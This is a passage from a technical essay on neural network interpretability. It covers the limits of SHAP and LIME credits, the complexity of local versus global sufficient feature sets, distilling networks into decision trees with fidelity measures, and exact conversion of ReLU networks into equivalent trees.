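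SHAP also seems to be local only in the sense that it explains one output, not in the way that LIME is. Lundberg and Lee show that a weighted fit like LIME's can produce SHAP credits, but the weights do not favour copies close to the original. With ten features, a copy that keeps nine of the original values gets a weight of 0.1, as does a copy that keeps only one, while a copy that keeps five gets a seventieth of that. Erasmus and colleagues nevertheless write that both methods pick out a neighbourhood by measuring the distance between inputs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg leave SHAP out of their general account of local explanations because it is unclear which region its credits would describe and which simple model would apply there.

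### What a credit does not reveal

Erasmus and colleagues hold that a local interpretation provides counterfactual information about a single output by identifying which features would change that output if they were altered. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that SHAP credits do not generally provide this information.

With 5 and −5 as the background, the absolute value network's average output is 5, so the input 1 gets a SHAP credit of 1 − 5 = −4. The slope at 1 is positive, so lowering the input slightly would reduce the output, even though the credit is negative.

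Adding a third unit that subtracts 8 × ReLU(x − 4) from the network's output changes nothing for inputs up to 4. But the output for 5 drops from 5 to −3, so the average background output drops to 1 and the credit at the input 1 becomes 0. If the unit subtracts 10 × ReLU(x − 4) instead, the credit becomes +1. The three networks behave identically near the input 1, but the credit there is negative for the first, zero for the second and positive for the third.

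Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this. It applies to any method whose credits add up to the difference between the output and the average background output, and that treats each feature separately when the model is a sum of one-feature functions. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a background input to the actual one. The model must be flexible enough to bend far from the input, as ReLU networks are, and some of the background must lie outside the neighbourhood in question. Under these conditions, the credits may be no better than guessing for telling apart two kinds of local behaviour, such as rising and falling.

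This describes the worst case, and trained networks might not reach it. So Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They tested whether credits could show which direction to move a feature to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to a feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did much better than guessing on the images.

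A defender of SHAP can reply that the credits correctly explain the difference from the average output, and a loan applicant may want to know why the bank scored her lower than other people. But the answer can mislead her if she uses it to decide what to change before she applies again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first define the question and then test it directly by altering the input and running the model again. In one of their examples, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of cases in which a 5% change in any of ten pixels affects a model's output, without false alarms. This estimate assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change.

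### Why local results do not add up to a global one

Averaging explanations of individual predictions does not always produce an accurate account of the whole model. The absolute value network has a slope of 1 for every positive input and −1 for every negative one, so its average slope over a balanced set of inputs is 0, the same as that of a network that ignores its input.

Averaging the absolute slopes gives 1, which shows that the input matters but not that its effect changes direction at zero. Researchers in many sciences similarly average absolute SHAP values over a dataset and discard the features with the lowest scores. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that discarding a feature this way can be unsafe even when its score is exactly zero.

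They use data that lie on a ring, but four data points are enough to show the problem: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Let the model be f = x₁ × (1 − 4x₂²). The output equals x₁ at all four points, yet with these points as the background, SHAP gives x₁ no credit at any of them. At (1, 0), for instance, fixing x₁ = 1 and drawing x₂ from the data gives an output of 1 half the time and −3 the other half, which averages to −1. The average output with neither feature fixed is 0, so fixing x₁ first changes the average by −1. Fixing x₁ after x₂ changes it from 0 to 1. SHAP averages these two changes, −1 and 1, so x₁ gets no credit and x₂ gets all of it.

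This happens because SHAP mixes values from different data points and so runs the model on combinations such as (1, 1) that never occur in the data. The model's behaviour on these combinations can cancel out its behaviour on real cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data separately before calculating the credits, so that the average also includes such combinations. In the four-point example, the credit for x₁ at (1, 1) is −2, and its average absolute credit rises from 0 to 0.5. They prove that if a feature's credits are zero everywhere on the shuffled data's range, the feature has no effect there, and that if its average absolute credit is small, removing it has a small effect.

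Ribeiro and colleagues instead kept the local explanations separate. Their program chooses a few predictions whose explanations together cover as many of the important features as possible, and a person reads those explanations. They tried it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on the test posts. The explanations showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and appeared almost only in the atheism group. On a new collection of web pages, its accuracy was 57.3%, while a version trained without many of these words reached 69%. People without expertise in machine learning were good at picking the better classifier from the explanations, and they did better with the program's selection than with a random one. Because they saw explanations of only some predictions, they could find a fault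 but could not rule out others.

### Is a local explanation easier to find?

Whether a local interpretation takes less work than a global one depends on the model and the question. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) studies sufficient sets of features, which determine the output whatever values the other features take. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a high income or a guarantor. Either feature alone is sufficient for an applicant who has both, but the refusal of an applicant who has neither depends on both features. A globally sufficient set has to work for every possible applicant, so here it must contain both features.

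We can use complexity classes to compare how hard it is to find the smallest sufficient set. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. NP-complete and coNP-complete problems have no polynomial-time method unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are thought to be harder still.

| Model | Smallest set for one input | Smallest set for all inputs |
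|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| ReLU network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

In a linear classifier, each feature changes one applicant's score by a known amount, so we can explain the decision by picking the strongest features until the rest could not reverse it. To do the same for all applicants at once, we have to check that no combination of the remaining features could move the score across the threshold, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of those features.

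For trees and networks, by contrast, the smallest sufficient set of features is easier to find for the whole model than for a single input, because a model has only one minimal global set. We can remove unnecessary features in any order and always end up with that set. A single input can have exponentially many minimal sets, and finding the smallest means searching among them. In networks, though, it is harder to check globally whether a feature is necessary. The check takes polynomial time for one output but is coNP-complete for every output.

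The global set is easier to find in a network partly because it is less informative. It contains every feature that could ever affect the output, which for the mammogram network may be nearly every pixel. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) therefore studies sets that determine the output only with a given probability. Suppose the bank approves anyone with a high income or a guarantor, and that half of all applicants have a high income and, independently, half have a guarantor. The bank approves a woman with a low income and a guarantor. If we know nothing about her, the chance that the decision is "approve" is 75%. If we learn that her income is low, the chance falls to 50%, so learning a true fact about her makes the actual decision harder to predict.

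They prove that this cannot happen on average over all applicants. In the example, the average chance of predicting the decision is 62.5% with no facts, 75% with the income and 100% with both. A program can therefore start with all the features and drop them one by one until removing any other would lower the average too much. No smaller subset of the remaining features would then be enough. Over a fixed dataset, this takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks. The equivalent task for a single input is NP-hard for neural networks.

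But the 75% for income is an average of certainty about people with high incomes and even odds for everyone else. The woman with the guarantor is in the second group, so the global result that income matters does not explain her approval, and only the local explanation includes the guarantor.

The gap between local and global does not appear for every kind of explanation. According to *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025), two common versions of SHAP take polynomial time both for one input and as an average over inputs, for decision trees, linear regression and tree ensembles that predict numbers. This holds when the inputs follow a hidden Markov model, a standard statistical model of sequences. Sufficient sets, however, can be hard even to approximate. Bassan and colleagues (2026) prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a set within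 any bounded multiple of the smallest size for a single output of a network. LIME runs quickly because it does not look for such a set. It fits a weighted sum to a sample of altered copies of the input and guarantees nothing about copies outside the sample.

### This case and the next one

An applicant who does not trust a bank could compare its local explanation with the decisions other people received, if some of them fall within the region the explanation covers. If there are 20 independent features and the region covers half of the applicants on each, only about one person in a million falls inside it, and the chance of finding even one among 10,000 applicants is about 1%. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the smaller the regions are, the more data an auditor needs. They conclude that with many features, people who see only decisions and explanations cannot check whether a company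 has made the explanations up. An auditor would need access to the model itself.

Even a faithful explanation of one prediction supports only a guess about others. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow that it had labelled a wolf. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible feature. After the students saw which patches of each photograph had most influenced the prediction, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Those 25 were right, since the researchers had chosen the training photographs to produce this fault. But each explanation covered one photograph, so "it detects snow" was a generalization that the students would have needed more photographs to test.

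Some local explanations extend to other cases because they state where they apply. From "for every positive input, the output equals the input", we can predict the small network's output for 7 but not for −7. Anchors, a later method from Ribeiro and colleagues, similarly aims to find a range of values for certain features within which the model almost always gives the same answer, so an applicant inside the range can expect the same decision. A saliency map or a list of SHAP credits has no such range. It gives a radiologist some evidence of why the network graded one patient's image as dense, but no certain basis for predicting the next patient's grade.

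## How closely can a simple model approximate a network?

A radiologist who wants to predict the network's grade for the next patient needs a general description of how it grades mammograms. The full network is one such description, but nobody can read it, so an approximative interpretation replaces it with a simpler model whose outputs are close to the network's. Erasmus and colleagues write the network and the simpler model as functions f and g.

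How close two things are depends on what we compare. Mice may resemble humans in how they respond to a drug, as Erasmus and colleagues point out, but not in eloquence. For two functions, one measure they suggest is the squared difference between the outputs, added up over a set X of inputs:

∫ (f(x) − g(x))² dx

Squaring makes one large gap count for more than several small ones. The integral does not depend on how either function reaches its output, so g may work quite differently from f. The integral also covers only the inputs in X, so g may be far from f elsewhere.

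A simple model can approximate a network locally, as when LIME fits a weighted sum around one input. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports that the fit of such simple local models drops sharply as the network becomes more complex. A weighted sum is usually too rigid to approximate a network over all inputs, so global approximations mostly use decision trees.

### Close to the network or close to the truth

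Fidelity measures how well a simple model matches the network. If the outputs are classes, it is the share of inputs on which the two give the same answer. If they are numbers, it is often R². Accuracy compares a model with the correct answers, so a perfect copy of a bad network has perfect fidelity but poor accuracy. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) separates fidelity from accuracy by fitting its tree to a network's predictions rather than the true labels, so any disagreement with those predictions is an error in the tree.

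*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) compares three models that predict medical insurance costs. A network reached an R² of 0.87 on the data, and a linear model fitted to the same data reached 0.78. A second linear model, fitted to the network's outputs, reached 0.92 on those outputs but only 0.67 on the data. The linear model fitted to the data would therefore have been a better guide to insurance costs than the one fitted to the network.

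The gap is suspiciously large. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits to plentiful data, these numbers would imply that a linear correction could raise the network's R² to about 0.98. Part of the gap may therefore come from the training procedure or a small test set. Fidelity and accuracy are still different measures, whatever the size of the gap in this example.

### Distilling a network into a tree

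A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether x is greater than 0.5. Each series of answers leads to a leaf, which holds one output for all the inputs that end up there. To distil a network into a tree, a program takes these steps:

1. Collect inputs or generate them, for instance by adding random noise to real examples.
2. Run the network on each input and record its output.
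3. Try many possible questions and keep the one that splits the inputs into the two groups with the most uniform outputs.
4. Repeat step 3 within each group until the tree reaches a limit on its depth or its number of leaves.
5. Give each leaf the average output of its inputs, or the most common one.
6. Measure the tree's fidelity on fresh inputs.

*ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for querying explanations, approximates a network with a decision tree. Of the five core lines of code, two create and train the network, one records its predictions, and two fit the tree, which has a depth of 3 and so at most eight leaves.

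Step 3 considers only the next question, so the finished tree may not be the best one of its size. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, notes that existing solvers can search for the best small tree for a dataset. If a network's outputs replace the true labels, these solvers can search for a tree that imitates the network.

### How the error falls as the tree grows

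Suppose we approximate the absolute value network with a tree, for inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, and divide this range into leaves of equal width. The best output for each leaf is the network's average output there. With four leaves, the tree returns 0.75 for inputs below −0.5 or above 0.5, and 0.25 for inputs in between. The mean squared error below is the integral of the squared error divided by the length of the range.

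| Leaves | Mean squared error | R² | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0833 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.0833 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.0208 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.0052 | 0.94 | 0.125 |
| 16 | 0.0013 | 0.98 | 0.0625 |

A leaf of width w on one side of the bend has a mean squared error of w²/12, so halving the width divides the error by four. The tree with four leaves already shows that outputs are small near zero and large far from it. The tree with 16 leaves is much closer to the network, but a reader has to find the V shape in a list of 16 numbers.

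Cutting the range at zero, where the output bends, doesn't reduce the error at first, because the average output is 0.5 on both sides. A person would start there, but a program that picks each cut for its immediate reduction in error would not. The best single cut is at about 0.618, which lowers the error to 0.061. A cut at −0.618 is equally good, so the random choice of inputs decides which one the tree uses first.

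Erasmus and colleagues stress that trees are universal approximators. For any continuous function on a bounded range, and any error above zero, some finite tree stays within that error, but the theorem doesn't limit the tree's size. With leaves of equal width, staying within 0.01 of the absolute value takes 100 leaves, and staying within 0.001 takes 1,000, although the network has only two units. The guarantee also holds only within the range. For the input −3, the tree with four leaves returns 0.75, while the network returns 3.

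With more inputs, a tree needs many more leaves to reach the same accuracy. A network of 20 units can add up the absolute values of ten independent inputs. A tree that cuts the range of each input into four has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 leaves, and its R² is 0.75, the same as a four-leaf tree achieved for one input. A less regular tree could be smaller, but Erasmus and colleagues expect distilling useful networks to produce very large trees in practice.

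A good small tree may also exist but be hard to find quickly. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) notes that learning decision trees is NP-hard and offers a polynomial-time method that uses the network's internal representations as well as its outputs. The method assumes that these representations linearly encode each partial path through the tree.

The user therefore has to choose between a closer tree and a more readable one. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) expresses this choice as minimising the error plus λ times the complexity, where λ sets how much complexity counts. If complexity is the number of leaves, the best tree in the table has four leaves when λ is 0.01 and eight when λ is 0.001. The choice of λ depends on what the user needs, not on the network. Erasmus and colleagues add that as the error shrinks, the benefit of simplification disappears and the only remaining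 benefit is a more familiar form, so approximation gradually turns into isomorphism.

### Early attempts and their numbers

Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced TREPAN, a program that builds a decision tree to approximate a trained network. It generated extra inputs for the network to label, so that it could consider at least 1,000 cases before choosing each question. It first expanded the parts of the tree that many inputs reached and where the tree often disagreed with the network. A question could combine conditions, for example whether at least two of three were true. Craven and Shavlik allowed at most 15 questions per tree. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly from data.

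| Task | Questions in TREPAN's tree | Fidelity | Network's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 11.8 | 94.1% | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% |
| Promoters (a kind of DNA region) | 9.2 | 85.7% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 10.0 | 92.4% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% |
| Congressional votes | 11.2 | 95.9% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% |

TREPAN's trees, with about ten questions each, matched the networks on 86% to 96% of test cases. They were also more accurate than the trees learned from data, which needed 155 questions for protein-coding DNA. On promoters, TREPAN's tree matched the true labels more often than it matched the network's predictions. The networks had one hidden layer of at most 40 units. Craven and Shavlik warned that some tasks might require very large trees to match a network closely.

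Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, changed the test that a decision tree applies at each node. Each node multiplies every pixel of an image by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability of branching right. The explanation of a decision is the list of weight patterns along the most probable path. On handwritten digits, a tree of depth 8 reached 94.45% accuracy when trained on the true labels, and 96.76% when trained on a mixture of the labels and a network's predictions. The network reached 99.21%.

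Frosst and Hinton do not report fidelity, but the accuracies put bounds on it. The tree and the network must have disagreed on at least 2.45% of the images, and on at most 4.03% if they never erred on the same image. On a dataset of letters, the tree reached 81.0% accuracy and the group of networks it was trained to imitate reached 95.9%, so they disagreed on between 14.9% and 23.1% of the letters.

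Erasmus and colleagues cite this work for their claim that distilled trees tend to be very large. A full tree of depth 8 has 255 nodes and, with 784 pixels per image, about 200,000 weights. Frosst and Hinton propose to classify with the tree itself, so the explanation describes the system in use and the network serves only to train it.

Distilling the same model repeatedly can also produce different trees. A random forest is a model that combines the predictions of many trees. In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) distilled one forest 100 times, generating new inputs each time. The distilled trees agreed with the forest on about 95% of cases, but their structures varied. All 100 had the same structure only when the program could generate up to a million inputs for each question in the tree. The extra inputs hardly changed the agreement, so a high fidelity score did not mean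 that the structure was stable.

The tie between 0.618 and −0.618 shows how this happens. Two trees that begin with different questions can be equally close to the network, and a reader of either tree might think its first question shows what most affects the network's output. Zhou and colleagues argue that this is acceptable if the tree replaces the model, since the tree then makes the decisions. If the tree is meant to explain the model, they want the same tree to appear each time.

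### Surrogates in 2026

In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a network to run a simulated power grid by choosing among 219 switching actions. They then distilled it into a decision tree with 100 leaves and a depth of 18, using only moments when at least one line was close to its limit. The tree chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states, and one of its top three in 99.9%. Most of this agreement probably comes from a single action, because one leaf covers 89.6% of the samples and always returns the same action.

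Dmitruka and Freivalds also measured which inputs each model depended on. The network depended mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, and the tree on how the parts of the grid were connected. An operator who read the tree to find out why the network switches would get the wrong reasons, even though the two usually take the same action. The tree was the better controller, keeping the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 simulations, compared with 37 for the network. That favors replacing the network with the tree, but it also means that the two behave differently over time.

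*J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses rules to imitate language models further trained to classify text, for example as spam or sarcasm. Each rule is a weighted sum of on/off variables, which record whether particular words, such as "worse", appear when a program translates the classifier's internal activations into words. These words need not be in the text. Across six tasks with two possible answers, rules with one variable matched the classifier on 76.7% of test texts on average, and rules with 16 variables on 88.8%. The match rate for the 16-variable rules ranged from 75.0% for sarcasm to 98.3% for spam.

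To use such a rule without the classifier, Gao and colleagues trained a small model to predict the 16 variables from the text. Fidelity was 91.1%, and it rose to 93.3% when they also trained the small model on the classifier's outputs. But the small model then predicted the variables less accurately, with its average F1 score (1 is perfect) falling from 0.686 to 0.655.

### What a high average can hide

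On the 281 test texts that the classifiers got wrong, Gao and colleagues found that the 16-variable rules gave the same answer as the classifier only 66.2% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. People often read explanations to understand a model's mistakes, but these rules were least reliable on those mistakes.

Two simple models can have the same average fidelity to a network but disagree with it on different cases. Suppose a network marks 40 of 1,000 scans as urgent. A tree with a single leaf that always returns "not urgent" agrees with the network on 960 scans, so its fidelity is 96%, but it misses all 40 that the network marks as urgent. Another tree marks 30 of those 40 as urgent, along with 30 that the network does not. It disagrees with the network on 10 + 30 = 40 scans, so its fidelity is also 96%. Only the second tree could help a radiologist predict which scans the network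 will mark as urgent.

Fidelity can also vary between groups in the data. Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices, leaving out the areas in the lowest and highest tenths by income, and fitted a linear model to the network's outputs. The linear model matched the network with an R² of about 0.65 for middle- and high-income areas, but only 0.29 for low-income areas. *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends flagging the regions of the input space where a global approximation is unreliable, and reporting the share of cases that a local one fits acceptably.

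### Useful falsehoods

An approximation is strictly a false account of the network, because it sometimes gives different outputs and works differently inside. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that such explanations must be wrong and that high-stakes decisions should not rest on them. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies that scientists often use false models. The ideal gas law, for example, assumes that gas particles do not interact. At low pressure and high temperature, the interactions make almost no difference to how pressure, volume and temperature are related, and leaving them out makes this plain. At high pressure the law fails, and physicists use other equations. Potochnik, in *Abandoning Veritism*, goes further, arguing that departures from the truth help scientific explanation, so the burden of proof lies with philosophers who insist on strict truth.

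Not every simplification helps, though. Sullivan gives the example of a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model let nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres but let nitrogen from farms travel much further, so it attributed too much of the pollution to farms. Sullivan adopts the philosopher Michael Strevens's view that an idealised model may distort only what makes no difference to the thing it explains. Sullivan finds that popular explanation methods, including those that rank features by importance, often fail this test.

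The test gives different results for different questions about the same tree. The tree with eight leaves is a good idealisation of the absolute value network for predicting how large the output will be. But its output is constant within each leaf, which suggests that a small change in the input usually has no effect. The network's slope is actually 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. Even a tree with a million leaves has this fault, because the squared error compares outputs, not slopes. Likewise, the power grid tree supports conclusions about which action the network will probably choose, but not about why.

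Oh's *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* defends approximations on similar terms. Oh argues that they can justify scientific conclusions if researchers state and test their limits, and calls this "bounded factivity". The defence excludes methods that do no better than chance. It answers the objection that any falsehood disqualifies an explanation well, but its conditions are hard for people who build surrogates to meet. Physicists know from theory when the gas law will fail, but most networks have no such theory, so researchers have to measure where the simple model goes wrong.

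### Stating the error

For inputs between −1 and 1, the output of the tree with eight leaves is always within 0.125 of the absolute value network's, and the typical gap is about 0.07. A user can predict that the network will output 0.875, give or take 0.125, for the input 0.9, and knows not to use the tree for inputs outside that range, such as 3.

Nobody can run the mammogram network on every possible image, so how often a tree matches it has to be estimated from a sample. If a tree matched the network on all of 3,000 new scans, it could still disagree on up to about one scan in 1,000, at 95% confidence, and on more if another hospital's machine produces different images. The estimate is less certain for rare cases. A tree that matches the network on 30 of 40 urgent scans might match it on 60% to 86% of all urgent scans.

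With such numbers, a radiologist can use a rule like "the network usually grades an image as dense if more than half of the breast looks white" to predict most of the network's grades, and knows roughly how often the rule will be wrong.

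## Can a network be rewritten exactly in a more familiar form?

A simple model that predicts most of a network's grades still gets the network's grades wrong for some patients. An isomorphic interpretation would have no such errors, because it replaces the network with an equivalent model in a more familiar form. Mathematicians call two structures isomorphic when a one-to-one matching between their elements preserves the relations among those elements. Multiplying positive numbers is isomorphic to adding their logarithms, since log(a × b) = log a + log b. For more than three centuries, people avoided slow long multiplication by looking up logarithms in a table and adding them.

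Erasmus and colleagues point out that a person can understand one form without understanding the other, just as they can understand an English sentence but not its Finnish equivalent. This makes the method useful, because someone who cannot follow a network may be able to follow an equivalent decision tree. They suggest that trees are popular for this purpose because tree-like structures are common in everyday life. They also list nearest-neighbour methods, which base their output on similar past cases, and fuzzy systems, whose rules can be partly true.

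### Close, equivalent or built alike

Erasmus and colleagues hold that approximation becomes isomorphism as the error shrinks. The absolute value network makes this doubtful. A tree with a fixed number in each leaf gets closer to the network as it grows, but no finite number of leaves brings the error to zero. Since equality is not a matter of degree, the tree never equals the network, however close it gets.

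Two systems are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input. The rule "square the input, then take the positive square root" is functionally equivalent to the absolute value network, but its intermediate steps differ. For the input −3, the rule computes 9 and then 3, while the network's two units return 0 and 3. The rule "keep a positive input and change the sign of any other" gives the same outputs and also matches the network's intermediate steps, because its test for a positive input succeeds exactly when the positive unit is on. A match in both the intermediate steps and the outputs is called a structural correspondence.

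The difference matters once somebody alters the network. If an engineer disables the negative unit, the network returns 0 for −3 and still returns 5 for 5. We can predict this from the sign rule, since we know which half of it the missing unit carried out. The square-root rule gives us no idea what will happen. (Researchers who trace circuits inside language models test their accounts with similar alterations.)

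The squared error compares only outputs, so even an error of zero would show at most functional equivalence on the inputs compared. If isomorphism includes structure, as it does in mathematics, reducing the error cannot turn an approximation into an isomorphism.

### From units to branches

Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, showed how to convert any network with piecewise linear activation functions into an exactly equivalent tree, provided that the tree's leaves can hold formulas instead of fixed numbers. An activation function is the rule that a unit applies to its sum, and it is piecewise linear if its graph consists of straight segments, as the rectifier's does.

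A rectifier multiplies its unit's sum by 1 if the sum is positive and by 0 otherwise. Once we know which units are on, the network contains nothing but multiplication by fixed numbers and addition, so its output is a weighted sum of the inputs. For a network with one hidden layer,

output = W₁ A₁ W₀ x

where x is the list of inputs, W₀ holds the weights of the hidden units and W₁ holds the output weights. A₁ contains a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off, so the activation pattern determines it completely. Multiplying out W₁ A₁ W₀ gives a single weight for each input, and the result is the effective weight matrix. A second hidden layer adds two factors, which gives W₂ A₂ W₁ A₁ W₀ x. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, include the biases by adding an input that always equals 1.

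In the absolute value network, let a₁ be 1 if the positive unit is on and a₂ be 1 if the negative unit is on. The effective weight is then a₁ − a₂, and there are four patterns.

| Positive unit | Negative unit | Effective weight | Output | Inputs with this pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | 1 | x | all positive inputs |
| off | on | −1 | −x | all negative inputs |
| off | off | 0 | 0 | only 0 |
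| on | on | 0 | 0 | none |

To turn a network into a tree, a program takes these steps:

1. Create one level of the tree for each hidden unit, starting with the first layer.
2. For each unit in the first layer, use the question whether its weighted sum of the inputs is positive.
3. In each branch, use the answers so far to work out the effective weights for the next layer, and write that layer's questions in terms of the original inputs.
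4. At the end of each branch, write down the weighted sum that applies to that activation pattern.

For the absolute value network, the first level of the tree tests whether x > 0 and the second tests whether −x > 0. No input reaches the leaf where both units are on, and only the input 0 reaches the leaf where both are off. The formula −x is also correct for 0, so we can remove both leaves and keep only the first test. If x is positive, the output is x, and otherwise it is −x. This is the definition of the absolute value in most school textbooks, and it holds for every input.

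Adding a second layer shows what the effective weights do. Suppose a third unit subtracts 1 from the network's output and applies a rectifier, so that the new network returns ReLU(|x| − 1). On the third level of the tree, this unit becomes two tests, x − 1 > 0 in the branch for positive inputs and −x − 1 > 0 in the branch for negative inputs.

Each question in the tree therefore tests the same sum as the unit it came from, and the answers match the unit's on and off states. Monke and colleagues conclude that the tree has the same "inner" logic as the network. This is only partly right, because the network computes the third unit's sum from the outputs of the first two units, while the tree recomputes it from x in every branch. A reader of the tree sees two questions that look unrelated and has to work out that both amount to asking whether |x| is greater than 1, a step that the network reuses.

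### The size of an exact tree

Aytekin also converted a network that had learned to return the square of its input. The full tree has 16 leaves, one for each pattern of four hidden units, and cleaning reduces these to five. The others are unnecessary because the network has a single input, x, so every question compares x with a threshold, and one answer often determines the next. If x is below −1, for example, it must also be below 0.

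Each of the five remaining leaves holds a straight line, and together the lines approximate x². The tree matches the network exactly, so it has the same error as the network in approximating x². With only five straight pieces, that error must reach at least 0.02 somewhere between −1 and 1.

The number of possible patterns doubles with each added unit. As Aytekin notes, a single layer of 64 units implies 2⁶⁴ branches, about 18 quintillion. The mammogram network has roughly 2.3 million on-or-off units for one modest-sized image, if we count every position of its sliding grids as a unit. Its full tree would have at least that many levels, and the number of leaves would have about 695,000 digits.

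The abstract of Aytekin's first version, from 11 October 2022, nevertheless claimed that the equivalence shows networks to be "interpretable by design" and makes the idea of a black box obsolete. The abstract of the third version, posted two weeks later, drops the phrase "interpretable by design". The change was sensible, because an exactly equivalent tree can still be too large for a person to understand. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) treats making sense to a person and reflecting the model accurately as separate criteria, and notes that a person can take in a whole tree if it is small. Exactness guarantees accuracy for a tree of any size, but doesn't limit the size.

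Most of the branches are empty. The enlarged absolute value network, with a thousand copies of each unit, has a full tree with 2,000 levels and 2²⁰⁰⁰ leaves, but every input except 0 ends up in one of two leaves, x or −x. Here, pruning the empty branches turns a tree that mostly reflects the network's wiring into one that reflects what the network computes.

### Building only the branches that data reach

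Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, had already described networks as collections of linear pieces, without arranging them in a tree. They proved that all inputs with the same activation pattern form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides and no dents. Within each region, the network is a linear classifier. Their method, OpenBox, runs the training data through the network and computes the linear classifier for every pattern that occurs. It can add classifiers for new patterns in later inputs.

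The networks used far fewer patterns than the theoretical maximum. A network with two inputs and 22 hidden units could have 4,194,304 patterns, but the 20,000 training points produced only 266. Two networks with ten hidden units each, which sorted small pictures of clothing, used 78 and 23 of 1,024 possible patterns. The units are not independent, because the state of a unit in a later layer depends heavily on the states of units in earlier layers.

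Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox with LIME on 600 test pictures from each clothing task. OpenBox's linear classifiers gave exactly the same predictions as the network. The predictions of LIME's simple models differed somewhat from the network's for telling ankle boots from bags and greatly for coats and pullovers, and some of their predicted probabilities lay outside the range from 0 to 1. Chu and colleagues also compared each picture's explanation with that of its nearest neighbour. OpenBox's explanations were identical for about half the pictures, because both pictures lay in the same region, while LIME's matched less well throughout.

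The exact explanations were not always easy to read. For coats and pullovers, the weights formed a cluttered pattern over the 784 pixels. Chu and colleagues also trained a network that could use only a few non-negative weights. Its explanations highlighted the collar and breast of the coat and the shoulder of the pullover, and test accuracy stayed almost the same (86.7% against 86.8%). But these explanations, though easier to read, described a different network. The original network did use the cluttered pattern to tell coats from pullovers.

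Monke and colleagues use the same shortcut to convert networks into trees. Their algorithm, RENTT, records the activation patterns of the training data and builds only the branches that at least one example follows. They compared its running time with that of an earlier exact algorithm on small networks, fitted a line to each set of times, and extended the lines to 10,000 hidden units. At that size, RENTT would take an estimated 160 to 1,900 seconds, and the earlier algorithm about 10⁵⁷ seconds.

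The second figure is probably much too low. A tree with every branch for 10,000 units would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ leaves, a number with 3,011 digits, and a line fitted to small networks cannot capture that growth. The estimate for RENTT is more believable, because the number of paths can't exceed the number of training examples. RENTT would still need 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory, and the current program handles only fully connected networks, so it could not convert the mammogram network.

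The trees are exact in practice, with the same accuracy or error as their networks on every dataset. But RENTT's tree for a network trained on the absolute value has 39 nodes, although one question would be enough. It is this large because the network was trained with 12 hidden units and the tree has a level for each. A larger network, with 96 hidden units and fewer than 6,000 weights, predicts the type of forest on a patch of land from 54 measurements, and its tree has 7,638,684 nodes.

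Even a short path through such a tree is hard to read. An ordinary decision tree contains questions like "is the elevation above 3,000 metres?", but each question in these trees can involve a weighted sum of all 54 measurements. Monke and colleagues acknowledge this and call the interpretability of the trees "theoretical" unless somebody simplifies them further. Few people have seen trees like these, even if ordinary decision trees are familiar from everyday life, as Erasmus and colleagues suggest.

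### Is the pruned tree still exact?

A tree that contains only the branches the training data reached is exact for every input in the same regions as those data, because one example is enough to determine the formula for its whole region. If the only training input for the absolute value network were 2, the pruned tree would be the single leaf x. It would give the right output for 7 but have no path for −3.

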